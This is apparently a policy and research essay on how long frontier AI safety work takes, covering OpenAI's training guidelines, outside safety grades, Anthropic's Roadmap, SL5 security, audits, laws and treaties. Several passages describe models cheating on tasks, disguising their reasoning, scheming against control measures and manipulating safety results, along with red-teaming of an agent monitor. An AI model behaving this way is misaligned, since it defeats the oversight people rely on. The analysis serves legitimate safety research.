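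Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat on their tasks. They should also track how often models realise they are being tested, and block progress if the rate passes a set threshold. The automated graders that assign rewards should not see the model's reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning learns to disguise its real reasoning. Developers should use unfinished copies of the new model to attack the sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment that contains it during training. They should keep unalterable records of the agents' actions, and a live monitoring system should be able to alert someone on call and pause the run automatically.

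The September proposal is far more practical than Hobbhahn's sketch, and hiding the reasoning from the graders partly addresses his worry about models that learn to hide their scheming. But its guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. They therefore don't cover the internal use of a model to automate research, which is what matters most here.

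OpenAI filled part of this gap in November. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves to outside customers, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, and it has concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access. The arrangements for rejecting a model are looser. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but OpenAI does not promise that somebody independent will see each one.

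OpenAI also hasn't said what a passing safety case looks like. Its later proposal for shared industry rules would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at successive capability thresholds, beginning with how well people can monitor the model. But the proposal leaves open both the exact threshold and the way to pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. OpenAI also says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*). This is a sound rule for when parts of a plan are missing, but it can't bind anyone until somebody defines "safely".

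The blogger thezvi was unsure that the September guidelines would be enough but thought they would be a vast improvement on current practice if fully implemented. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi also welcomed plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That is about the earliest date Anthropic has given for AGI, and the body would consist of companies overseeing one another.

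### The grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, publishes the most systematic outside index of how prepared the companies are. In summer 2025, its panel gave no company more than a D for existential safety, which covers planning for AI at or beyond human level. That winter, the best grade was still a D, and five of the eight companies failed, according to The Independent.

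The Future of Life Institute compared all eight companies' plans for the winter edition. It found research agendas and safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no explicit strategy for keeping AGI aligned or under control. It found no existential safety strategy at all from Meta or xAI, though both had begun to engage with the subject, and no public policy on existential risk from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, replied that it did not yet have an explicit strategy but was working on one. None of the eight had published a plan that quantified the risk of losing control. One of the few dated goals came from Amodei, who wanted tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems".

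The companies publish a lot about safety, but much of it describes results without describing the work needed to achieve them. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists robustness among its safeguards, meaning that users can't get harmful help from a model even by tricking it. Anyone building the safeguard would still need to know how to achieve that, who is responsible and when it is due.

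For the newest edition, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in each area without using fixed weights. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get an overall grade. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in the two areas closest to planning.

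| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The highest grade for existential safety in the institute's table is a D+, although the accompanying text says that no company exceeds a C-. Either way, the leading companies' grades have hardly changed since summer 2025, while the dates they forecast for AGI are now a year closer.

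The grades are a rough guide to whether a plan exists. Only one of the four indicators for existential safety is about strategy. The others cover internal monitoring, the company's own safety research and its support for outside researchers, so a company could raise its grade with good papers and still have no plan. The institute also can't see what companies keep private, so a secretive company with a good plan would score badly. It says, for example, that it cannot assess spending on protecting model weights and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

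Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the panel includes several prominent people who share the institute's concern about advanced AI. A less concerned panel would probably have given higher marks, but it would still have had trouble finding the missing strategies, since the institute looked for them in the companies' publications and asked the companies directly.

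Few companies have answered the criticism in public. Five of the nine (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) filled in the 2026 survey. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, to which customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else. Concentrated power is a serious concern, but customers' controls can't help if a model becomes dangerous before Mistral releases it.

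### How complete is complete?

People disagree about how sure the developer has to be that the parts of its plan will work. Hobbhahn asked only for the minimum that might avert catastrophe, while others want the kind of assurance that regulators expect of a nuclear plant. The choice affects the deadlines, since Hobbhahn would settle for the fourth RAND level of security and stricter critics want the fifth, which takes longer to build. The choice matters less for parts that don't exist, since a developer without an independent reader for its safety case would fall short of either standard.

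In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that companies would have a less than 20 percent chance of meeting the stricter standard, which he called a high-assurance safety case, if they built AI within four years that outperforms top human experts across intellectual work. Such a case is an auditable argument that the risk to humanity's survival is very low, for example less than 0.25 percent in total over the whole life of a company.

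One reason was security. Greenblatt thought the case would very likely need RAND's fifth security level, and that no company was likely to reach it in four years. The other reason was scheming. He saw about a 15 percent chance that everything researchers can observe about a model, from its design to its behaviour in experiments, would point away from scheming. Even in that favourable case, he would still put the probability of scheming at around 3 percent. Reaching 0.25 percent would take a further thirteenfold reduction. Control might provide some of it, but he thought there was perhaps a 40 percent chance that a company could not get even a tenfold reduction from control and remain competitive.

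A company may well be safe and still be unable to show it. If there is an 80 percent chance that scheming won't be a problem, things will probably turn out fine, but the company can't tell in advance whether they will. A safety case has to settle that question for a sceptical auditor. Greenblatt thought that relaxing the limit to 5 percent would make the safety case easier, but that it would probably still need the fifth level of security.

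In many circumstances, Greenblatt would not want a company that is notably more responsible than its competitors to pause, even if it cannot yet make the safety case for such an AI. He expected that the company would have to wait many years and would lose its place as a leading developer unless its rivals stopped too. Less careful companies would then build the AI anyway. If the careful company stays in the race, it can use its own powerful AI to reduce the danger from everyone else's, even though that AI's safety is imperfectly assured.

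This reasoning depends on the company being more responsible than the others, and its own leaders are poor judges of that. Greenblatt expected the heads of less responsible companies to reason the same way. If they all do, each will go ahead without a high-assurance case because it believes the others are worse, and at least one of them will be wrong. He also set aside the possibility of a pause that binds every major developer, which would remove the main reason for going ahead. His argument does not excuse a company from writing the plan. A developer that intends to proceed at a 5 percent risk can still say so, name the person who accepted that figure, and state the level of risk at which it would stop.

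## How long safety work takes inside a company

AI developers seldom publish both the start and finish dates of their safety work. Most of the published dates come from Anthropic, which has published its safety policy since 2023 and a list of safety goals, most with dates, since February 2026. Any estimate for the industry therefore relies heavily on one company, which also has the best safety grades.

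Some of these dates record finished work and others are forecasts. The records are better evidence because they include every delay that happened, such as an engineer leaving or staff moving to a more urgent project, while a forecaster can only allow for the delays they think of. But the finished work is the easier work. Nobody has yet secured an AI model against the most capable states or shown that a superhuman system will do what its developers want, so for those parts of a safety plan there are only forecasts.

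### ASL-3, from policy to practice

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter requirements for more capable models. ASL-3 includes a deployment standard, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and a security standard, meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights.

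Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). On 15 October 2024, it wrote that its teams were still developing the ASL-3 safeguards. It activated them for the relevant models in May 2025, according to its post about the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026). Going from a written requirement to working protections therefore took about 20 months.

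The deployment half relies on classifiers, separate models that read what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back, and block dangerous material. Anthropic also needed access controls for trusted users with exemptions, rewards for outsiders who found weaknesses, and staff to track what attackers were doing. Getting departments to cooperate probably took some of the 20 months. Anthropic says its safety goals often require many people to coordinate across separate reporting lines, and it credits the policy with bringing about that coordination for ASL-3.

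Twenty months could be too high or too low an estimate for the next set of safeguards. Anthropic may have had little reason to hurry before it had a model that might need the protections, and if so, a company in a rush could finish sooner. But the next set could also take longer, because Anthropic was able to change the standard it was building to, and revised the policy three times during that period, most recently on 14 May 2025. The ASL-3 deployment safeguards also only had to stop fairly weak attackers. Anthropic says it could put ASL-3 in place on its own and at reasonable cost, but that the stronger protections in its old policy might be "outright impossible" without other companies and governments.

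Gathering evidence takes time too. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' knowledge of biology was. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic notes that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A safety case that relies on such evidence will tend to describe an older model than the one it is supposed to cover.

### The Roadmap, goal by goal

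When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it added the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap's goals are meant to be ambitious but achievable, and Anthropic says they are not hard commitments. An archive, *Previous goals*, keeps the wording and date of each goal Anthropic has since finished or changed, so outsiders can compare what the company planned with what it did.

| Goal | Original date | Latest date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
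|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start long-shot security projects | 1 April 2026 | Unchanged | Done by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Unchanged | Done on 29 March |
| Study and small prototype of work under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" on 30 September |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Unchanged | Done on 30 September |
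| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Unchanged | Done by 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution (alignment) | 1 October 2026 | None | Retired on 19 October, partly done |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged | Done on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged | Open |
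| Company-wide security upgrade | 1 July 2027 | Unchanged | Open, with more work added |

In October, Anthropic also added two policy goals, which are due by mid-January 2027.

The delayed project was a study of what Anthropic's work would look like under extreme security, including isolated networks. On 2 April, Anthropic gave itself 43 days for the initial phase, which consisted of an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, with ten days left, it postponed the deadline by 138 days. The phase took 181 days, more than four times the original allowance.

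Anthropic said it had decided to put the resources into its company-wide security upgrade, which it expected to do more for safety. That may well have been the right decision. Neither project needed the other's results, so a dependency diagram would show them as independent, but they competed for the same resources. A planner who assumes that independent projects can all run at once will therefore get dates that are too early.

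Red-teaming means attacking your own safeguards to find weak points. Anthropic wanted a red-teaming method that found at least as many ways past its classifiers as all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined. It was only moderately confident of achieving this by January 2027, because it was a research problem and "progress may be hard to predict". It finished in seven and a half months instead of ten and a half, with an automated system that it tested on its biological weapons classifiers.

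Anthropic only partly met its alignment goal. It had planned to check systematically that its training followed Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company kept the public document up to date and made alignment assessments a routine part of its reports on new models. It also had Claude review a sample of its training data and rewards for anything that contradicted the Constitution, but stopped doing this regularly because the review found nothing that its existing checks had missed. Anthropic fell furthest short in testing its own safety arguments, which it did using models deliberately trained to misbehave, but "not as extensively as we had intended".

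The company retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date, saying it wanted to think more about which alignment goals were effective. The Roadmap's only remaining dated promise on alignment is to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

The company-wide security upgrade is the largest remaining job. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of its listed improvements by 1 July 2027. That is three months after 31 March 2027, the earliest date taken from its own forecast, and Anthropic does not name the upgrade among the goals it is likely to finish by then. In October, it expanded the upgrade to include the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, but did not move the date. Anthropic may be ahead of schedule and able to take on more, or the upgrade may be delayed.

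### How much slippage?

Seven of the ten goals had closed by 19 October. Four finished within about a week of their target dates, one finished three months early, one finished four and a half months late, and one ended incomplete. Anthropic seems to know roughly which of its goals are risky. It was highly confident about the data report and starting the security projects, and it completed both more or less on time. It was only moderately confident about the red-teaming and parts of the alignment goal, and only one of those went well.

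Two of the seven goals slipped, meaning they were more than a month late or stopped short of what the company planned. Even if the seven were a random sample of safety projects, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of slippage would run from about 4 to 71 percent.

The seven goals aren't a random sample, because Anthropic chose goals it thought it could reach. Three of the seven were documents or decisions, and two were prototypes. The monitoring and the security upgrade, both of which require changes across the company, aren't due yet. The Roadmap was only eight months old, so it couldn't contain a finished project that took two years.

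Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic also sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They still think the Roadmap makes it easier to assess how realistic Anthropic's plans are. No comparable record exists for OpenAI or Google DeepMind in the documents their critics have examined.

A company can meet a deadline by doing less than it planned, so dates alone don't show all slippage. Anthropic's study of extreme security was supposed to simulate physical protection to match the isolated networks, but the company says it did not focus on the physical protection. For its alignment goal, it cut back the testing of its own arguments.

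### Security against the most capable states

RAND published its scale in 2024, in a report on protecting model weights. Its researchers mapped 38 ways of attacking the weights and used them to define five security levels, or SLs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart explained in a 2025 conference talk, *Security*, that SL1 keeps out amateurs, SL3 keeps out criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that a state's hackers have made a priority target. SL2 stops professionals who are looking for an easy target, and SL4 protects against theft by states, except when the most capable states make it a top priority. Anthropic's similarly named ASLs are a separate scale that also covers misuse.

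When Anthropic explained why it was changing its policy, it quoted RAND's judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Sella Nevo, who worked on the RAND report, gives some of the reasons in an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. No existing facility can both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. A leading laboratory's software can run to billions of lines, and an attacker may need only one flaw. The US government has technology that protects hardware from tampering but has been reluctant to share some of it.

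Companies also need the government to test their security. Nevo wants the intelligence agencies to stage attacks on AI companies every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and deception of staff, because commercial testers can't imitate a state's most advanced operations. He also doubts that companies will pay for this level of security themselves, because a theft would harm many people besides the company, and a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't will fall behind.

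Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the SL5 Task Force, which brings together AI companies, chip suppliers, data-centre operators and national security specialists to make SL5 achievable. Thiergart thinks the government's usual methods won't work for AI companies without changes. Security clearances take too long, and many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens. The strict separation of information used in secret programmes would reduce productivity too much, and top engineers don't want to move to the desert to be near a data centre. There also isn't time to move the whole supply chain to the United States. Someone therefore has to invent substitutes for these methods, and Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running its models at all under SL5.

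### Estimates for building SL5

In May 2025 Thiergart gave the Task Force three years to make SL5 an option that companies could choose to adopt. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, wants companies to be able to put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to. The two periods add up to about 40 months.

In an essay for IFP, Nevo proposes a national effort over two to three years to coordinate the work that would make SL5 possible. For the data centre, the government would start with a feasibility study, then build a small pilot that could run finished models but not train large new ones, and then build full-scale facilities for tens of billions of dollars. Each step depends on the one before, so the data centre has its own critical path. Nevo doesn't promise that the full-scale facilities would be finished within the two to three years.

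The Task Force's work led to a draft standard, published in May 2026. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) states that keeping SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now". The first revision focuses on requirements that companies must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing their own abilities. From May 2026, the start of 2028 is 20 months away and the end of 2029 is 43.

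None of these figures was measured, and some are closer to wishes. Thiergart also said that the work needed to happen in one to two years because AGI might be less than two years away, so her figure is a deadline rather than an estimate of how long the work takes. Three years from May 2025 is May 2028, but a year later the target for the standard was 2028 or 2029, so the date may have slipped, and the time remaining may have shrunk by much less than a year.

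Thiergart ended her talk by saying that the effort was "probably about three years late". If she was assuming AGI in two years, this implies that the work takes five. She may not have meant the remark so exactly, but it suggests that she considered three years an optimistic estimate for the work. Greenblatt similarly doubted that any company would reach SL5 within four years. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, SL5 probably won't exist before AI can automate AI research.

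Even SL3, the middle of the scale, is still new to standards writers. In July 2026, two years after RAND's report, the agenda for a workshop at the US standards agency, NIST (2026), included a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and another on the Task Force's work. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate, because the companies don't publish their levels.

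### What Anthropic learned about isolated networks

One way to protect a model is air-gapping, which means keeping it on a network with no outside connection. In May 2026, after some initial discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". In effect, the company doubted that it could finish the work in the time its own forecast allowed.

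By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and run real kinds of work in them to see how much productivity it would lose. It had also looked at which systems would take longest to change, listed the controls it would need and started to put them into production. It planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". Its public update doesn't estimate how long full isolation would take, although a preliminary analysis of timelines was part of the original goal.

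This only partly answers the doubt from May. Running a finished model in isolation is easier than doing research in isolation, because a finished model needs only a narrow stream of inputs and outputs, while researchers constantly bring in code and data and start new experiments. Nevo's proposed pilot also starts with finished models for sensitive government work and leaves large-scale training for later. But a company that automates AI research will have its most dangerous model in the research environment, so it most needs to isolate that environment.

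A developer might not need SL5 immediately. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. It also recommends controls on insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to commit to SL4 itself and now only recommends it for the whole industry, so Anthropic has no published commitment to reach it by any date.

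I have found no published build time for SL4 in this literature.

 It presumably takes longer than Anthropic's current security upgrade, which should take about 16 months, and less time than SL5.

### Alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It formed a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, ten months into the four years, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said afterwards that the team had struggled to get computing power.

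The team's deadline would have been July 2027, eight months before OpenAI's current target for an automated AI researcher. The team never got close to that deadline, so the episode is little evidence of how hard alignment is. It does show that a four-year project depends on staff and funding that a company can withdraw long before the four years are up.

In setting the four-year figure, OpenAI also assumed it could build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work. A planner who uses the figure therefore can't shorten it further on the grounds that AI will speed up the research.

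Amodei's interpretability goal, to have tools by 2027 that detect most model problems, was narrower. He set it in April 2025, which allowed 20 months if he meant the start of 2027 or 32 if he meant the end. The Roadmap's alignment goal included a smaller step in that direction. Anthropic wanted to be able to use interpretability by October 2026 to learn something meaningful that it could not learn from a model's behaviour alone. It had only moderate confidence in this part of its alignment assessments, but high confidence in the others.

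In October Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of those assessments and that all its recent reports on new models included evidence from it. This is progress, but the company did not say what share of a model's problems its tools could detect, so outsiders can't tell how close the tools are to detecting "most" of them. Anthropic could still meet Amodei's goal by the end of 2027, but nothing published so far shows that it will.

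Anthropic warned that interpretability work on a new model might not be finished before the model's release. The official in charge of the policy can let staff start using a model before its alignment audit is complete, and Anthropic says this official usually will. Safety work may also get slower once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence in that case, because the AI might have manipulated the results.

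### Estimated lead times

The table gives lead times in months. Much of the work has already begun, so the remaining lead times are shorter.

For Anthropic's open goals, the central value is the time from February 2026 to the target date. The high value adds four and a half months, which is how late the study of extreme security ran. The low value for the security upgrade assumes it finishes three months early, as the red-teaming did. The monitoring goal was still open after eight months, so its low value can't be less than eight months.

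| Work | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype or research tool | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | Record: three finished Roadmap projects |
| Safeguards like ASL-3 | 7 | 20 | 30 | Record for the central value. The low value counts only from October 2024, and the high value is a guess that stronger safeguards take half as long again |
| Monitoring of all internal AI development | 8 | 10 | 15 | Forecast: Roadmap target |
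| Company-wide security upgrade | 13 | 16 | 21 | Forecast: Roadmap target |
| SL4 | 16 | 28 | 40 | Guess: between the central values for the security upgrade and SL5 |
| SL5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | Forecast: the SL5 standard for the low value, the Task Force's aims for the central value, and Thiergart's remark about being three years late for the high value |
| Interpretability that detects most model problems | 20 | 32 | Unknown | Forecast: Amodei's goal, read as the start or end of 2027 |
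| Alignment of superintelligence | 48 | Unknown | Unknown | Forecast: OpenAI's 2023 goal, whose team lasted ten months |

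## How long laws, outside auditing and international agreements take

A developer can hurry its own engineers, but other people decide when some parts of its safety plan are finished. Only governments can require its rivals to follow safety rules. An auditor that the developer controls isn't independent, and no limit on AI training will hold in China without China's consent. The developer can help by lobbying, letting inspectors in and paying for research.

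These lead times are easier to measure than those inside a company, because parliaments and treaty secretariats publish the dates of almost everything they do. But most of the cases come from outside AI, and it is unclear how well the time taken to agree a treaty on refrigerants predicts the time needed for one on computer chips.

### From bill to binding duty

In June 2026 Amodei complained that policy, "and especially legislation", moves very slowly (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). For example, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and EU lawmakers signed it almost 38 months later, on 13 June 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. But the technical standards for complying weren't ready, and in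 November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, about seven years after the Act was proposed.

The postponement took only eight months. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

Europe needs less time to regulate the most capable models than the high-risk dates suggest, because the high-risk duties mostly concern what customers do with AI. The European Parliament adopted its rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT in June 2023, and a version of them began to apply in August 2025, about 26 months later.

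American states have moved faster. California's SB 53 went from bill to signature in nine months and took effect three months later. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws make frontier developers publish a safety framework and their test results, according to the policy framework that accompanied Amodei's June essay. Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also requires audits from 2028. The legislative session began in January 2025, so the bill took at most about 19 months from introduction to signature.

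Legislators passed all of these laws in ordinary times. The table adds three that they passed in an emergency. Its months are rounded, so some rows don't add up exactly.

| Law | Bill to signature | Signature to duties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 38 | 42 and 50 | 79 and 87 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 38 | 14 | 51 |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | Under 19 | About 17 | Under 36 |
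| New York RAISE Act | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| California SB 53 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| US airport security law, 2001 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| EU Covid certificate, 2021 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | 0.2 | Mostly none | 0.2 |

The Commission proposed the Covid certificate five weeks before the AI Act, and the certificate was in use across the EU by July 2021. When EU institutions agree that they have to move quickly, they can evidently work more than ten times as fast as they did on the AI Act.

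The other emergency laws came after the disasters that prompted them, the pandemic and the attacks of 11 September 2001. A safety plan that relies on an emergency AI law would therefore need a smaller disaster first, serious enough to frighten legislators but not so serious that it is the target event. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looked like a candidate. By the end of September it had helped to produce a voluntary White House accord, but in November Amodei was still offering only an "early outline" of possible federal legislation.

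Even when a law passes quickly, training people to carry it out also takes time. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed the airport security law in two months, then allowed a year to put federal screeners in the airports, even though people can learn the job in weeks.

The table also leaves out bills that failed. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, was introduced in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took about 20 months to get a frontier AI law signed, more than twice the figure in the table.

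The developers' own proposals are at an even earlier stage. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets 15 January 2027 as the date for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. The company will publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one. If a legislator introduced the proposal as a bill the same day, it would take effect around January 2028 at California's speed and around November 2028 at New York's.

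### Getting auditors through the door

A company can bring in an outside auditor it already knows within weeks. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, so the process took at most 33 days. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the evaluators have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings.

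Much of the month was spent arguing about who would control the reports. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.

METR also had a head start because it had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since at least March. Newer evaluators are taking longer. In September Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but the details of Faculty's access were still unsettled. In mid-October Anthropic said its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage. It also reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work. The law Anthropic proposed in June would give developers six months after the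 rules take effect to hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That seems reasonable for a company starting from nothing.

The audit itself takes more time. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's 11 February sabotage risk report after 29 days, during which Anthropic sent it a revised version. METR took longer to review the section of Anthropic's risk reports that covers the case that its models won't cause a catastrophe by automating research. It published its review of that section of the February risk report on 8 May and, according to its list of updates, its review of the same section of the August report on 5 November. Each review came out about nine to fourteen weeks after the report. The May review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and by early June Anthropic had released the more powerful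 Mythos.

Narrower outside evaluations take less time. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their work less rigorous. They add that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

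### Licensing a profession

A developer that voluntarily gives an auditor access can also withdraw it. Compulsory audits require someone to write standards, decide who is qualified and give auditors a legal right of access. Little of this exists for frontier AI. A commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposals for federal policy read like a list of obligations but are "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, before a government could put a requirement for severe-risk evaluations into effect, it would have to decide what counts as passing one.

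Financial auditing shows roughly how long the sequence takes when politicians are in a hurry. After the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 30 July 2002, five and a half months after the bill was introduced. The act created a new regulator for the auditors of listed companies, and American audit firms had until 22 October 2003, 15 months after the signing, to register with it. The first compulsory audits of large companies' internal controls covered financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004, more than 27 months after the signing.

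Accounting was already a large profession with long-established standards. Illinois has allowed about 17 months for audits, which looks tight because the field has only a handful of experienced organisations. The audits may arrive on time but not be very good.

Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support deeper access for evaluators, including who pays them and how to protect their independence. If it meets that date, this description of what a law might contain will come three months after Amodei's commitment.

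### Tools to check a limit on training

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Amodei, who heads a leading developer, also signed it. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, added that people can manage the risks only if they build the tools "before we need them".

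Some of the missing tools are for verification, which lets one country check how another uses its AI chips without learning its secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might allow dangerous development only after an international body had approved a safety case. As a compromise, the paper mainly analyses limits on the computing power used in a model's initial training, because inspectors can count chips but the science of AI safety is still too immature for them to measure whether a model is safe.

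Inspectors would have to check what the chips are used for as well as count them, because a country could declare a data centre and then lie about its purpose. For example, they would want to know that the chips are running finished models and not training new ones. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds tools for these checks, describes the state of the art in August 2026. Amodo was developing a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips, while a large AI data centre has thousands of racks. The pilot would record network traffic and repeat some of the computation to check it. Another firm, Lucid Computing, was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the failures.

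Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the remaining work will take one to two years. Its writer contributed to a proposal that depends on the technology, so the estimate is more likely to be too short than too long. Amodo dates the field to a paper from spring 2020, so researchers took six years to reach single racks, although few people were working on it. One to two years is plausible only if governments or companies fund a much larger effort.

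A treaty can take years to come into force if it is signed before the parties trust their means of verifying it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in July 1974 that capped the size of underground nuclear tests, but the Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions well enough to catch a violation. In 1988, each country let the other measure a test on its territory. The treaty came into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed.

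### Four treaties, timed

The table counts in months from the start of formal negotiations.

| Treaty | Talks began | Talks to signature | Signature to force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russian nuclear arsenals) | May 2009 | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone-destroying chemicals) | December 1986 | 9.5 | 15.5 | 25 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests) | October 1958 | 57 | 2 | 59 |
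| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | November 1981 | 72 | 6 | 78 |

Both of the quick treaties built on earlier agreements. New START replaced a treaty whose inspections had run for 15 years, and the Montreal Protocol filled in a framework convention that countries had negotiated from 1982 to 1985. The other two had no such agreement to build on, and neither would an AI treaty. However, the Partial Test Ban went very fast at the end. The negotiators had been stuck on how to verify a ban on underground tests, so in July 1963 they left those tests out and agreed on the rest in ten days.

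These four are also the successes. Negotiators finished a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, and it still isn't in force.

The United States and China have so far been slow to cooperate on AI. They recognised the need for official talks in November 2023 and held the first meeting six months later, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). In November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't limit AI training.

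### Plan A and an agreement in 2029

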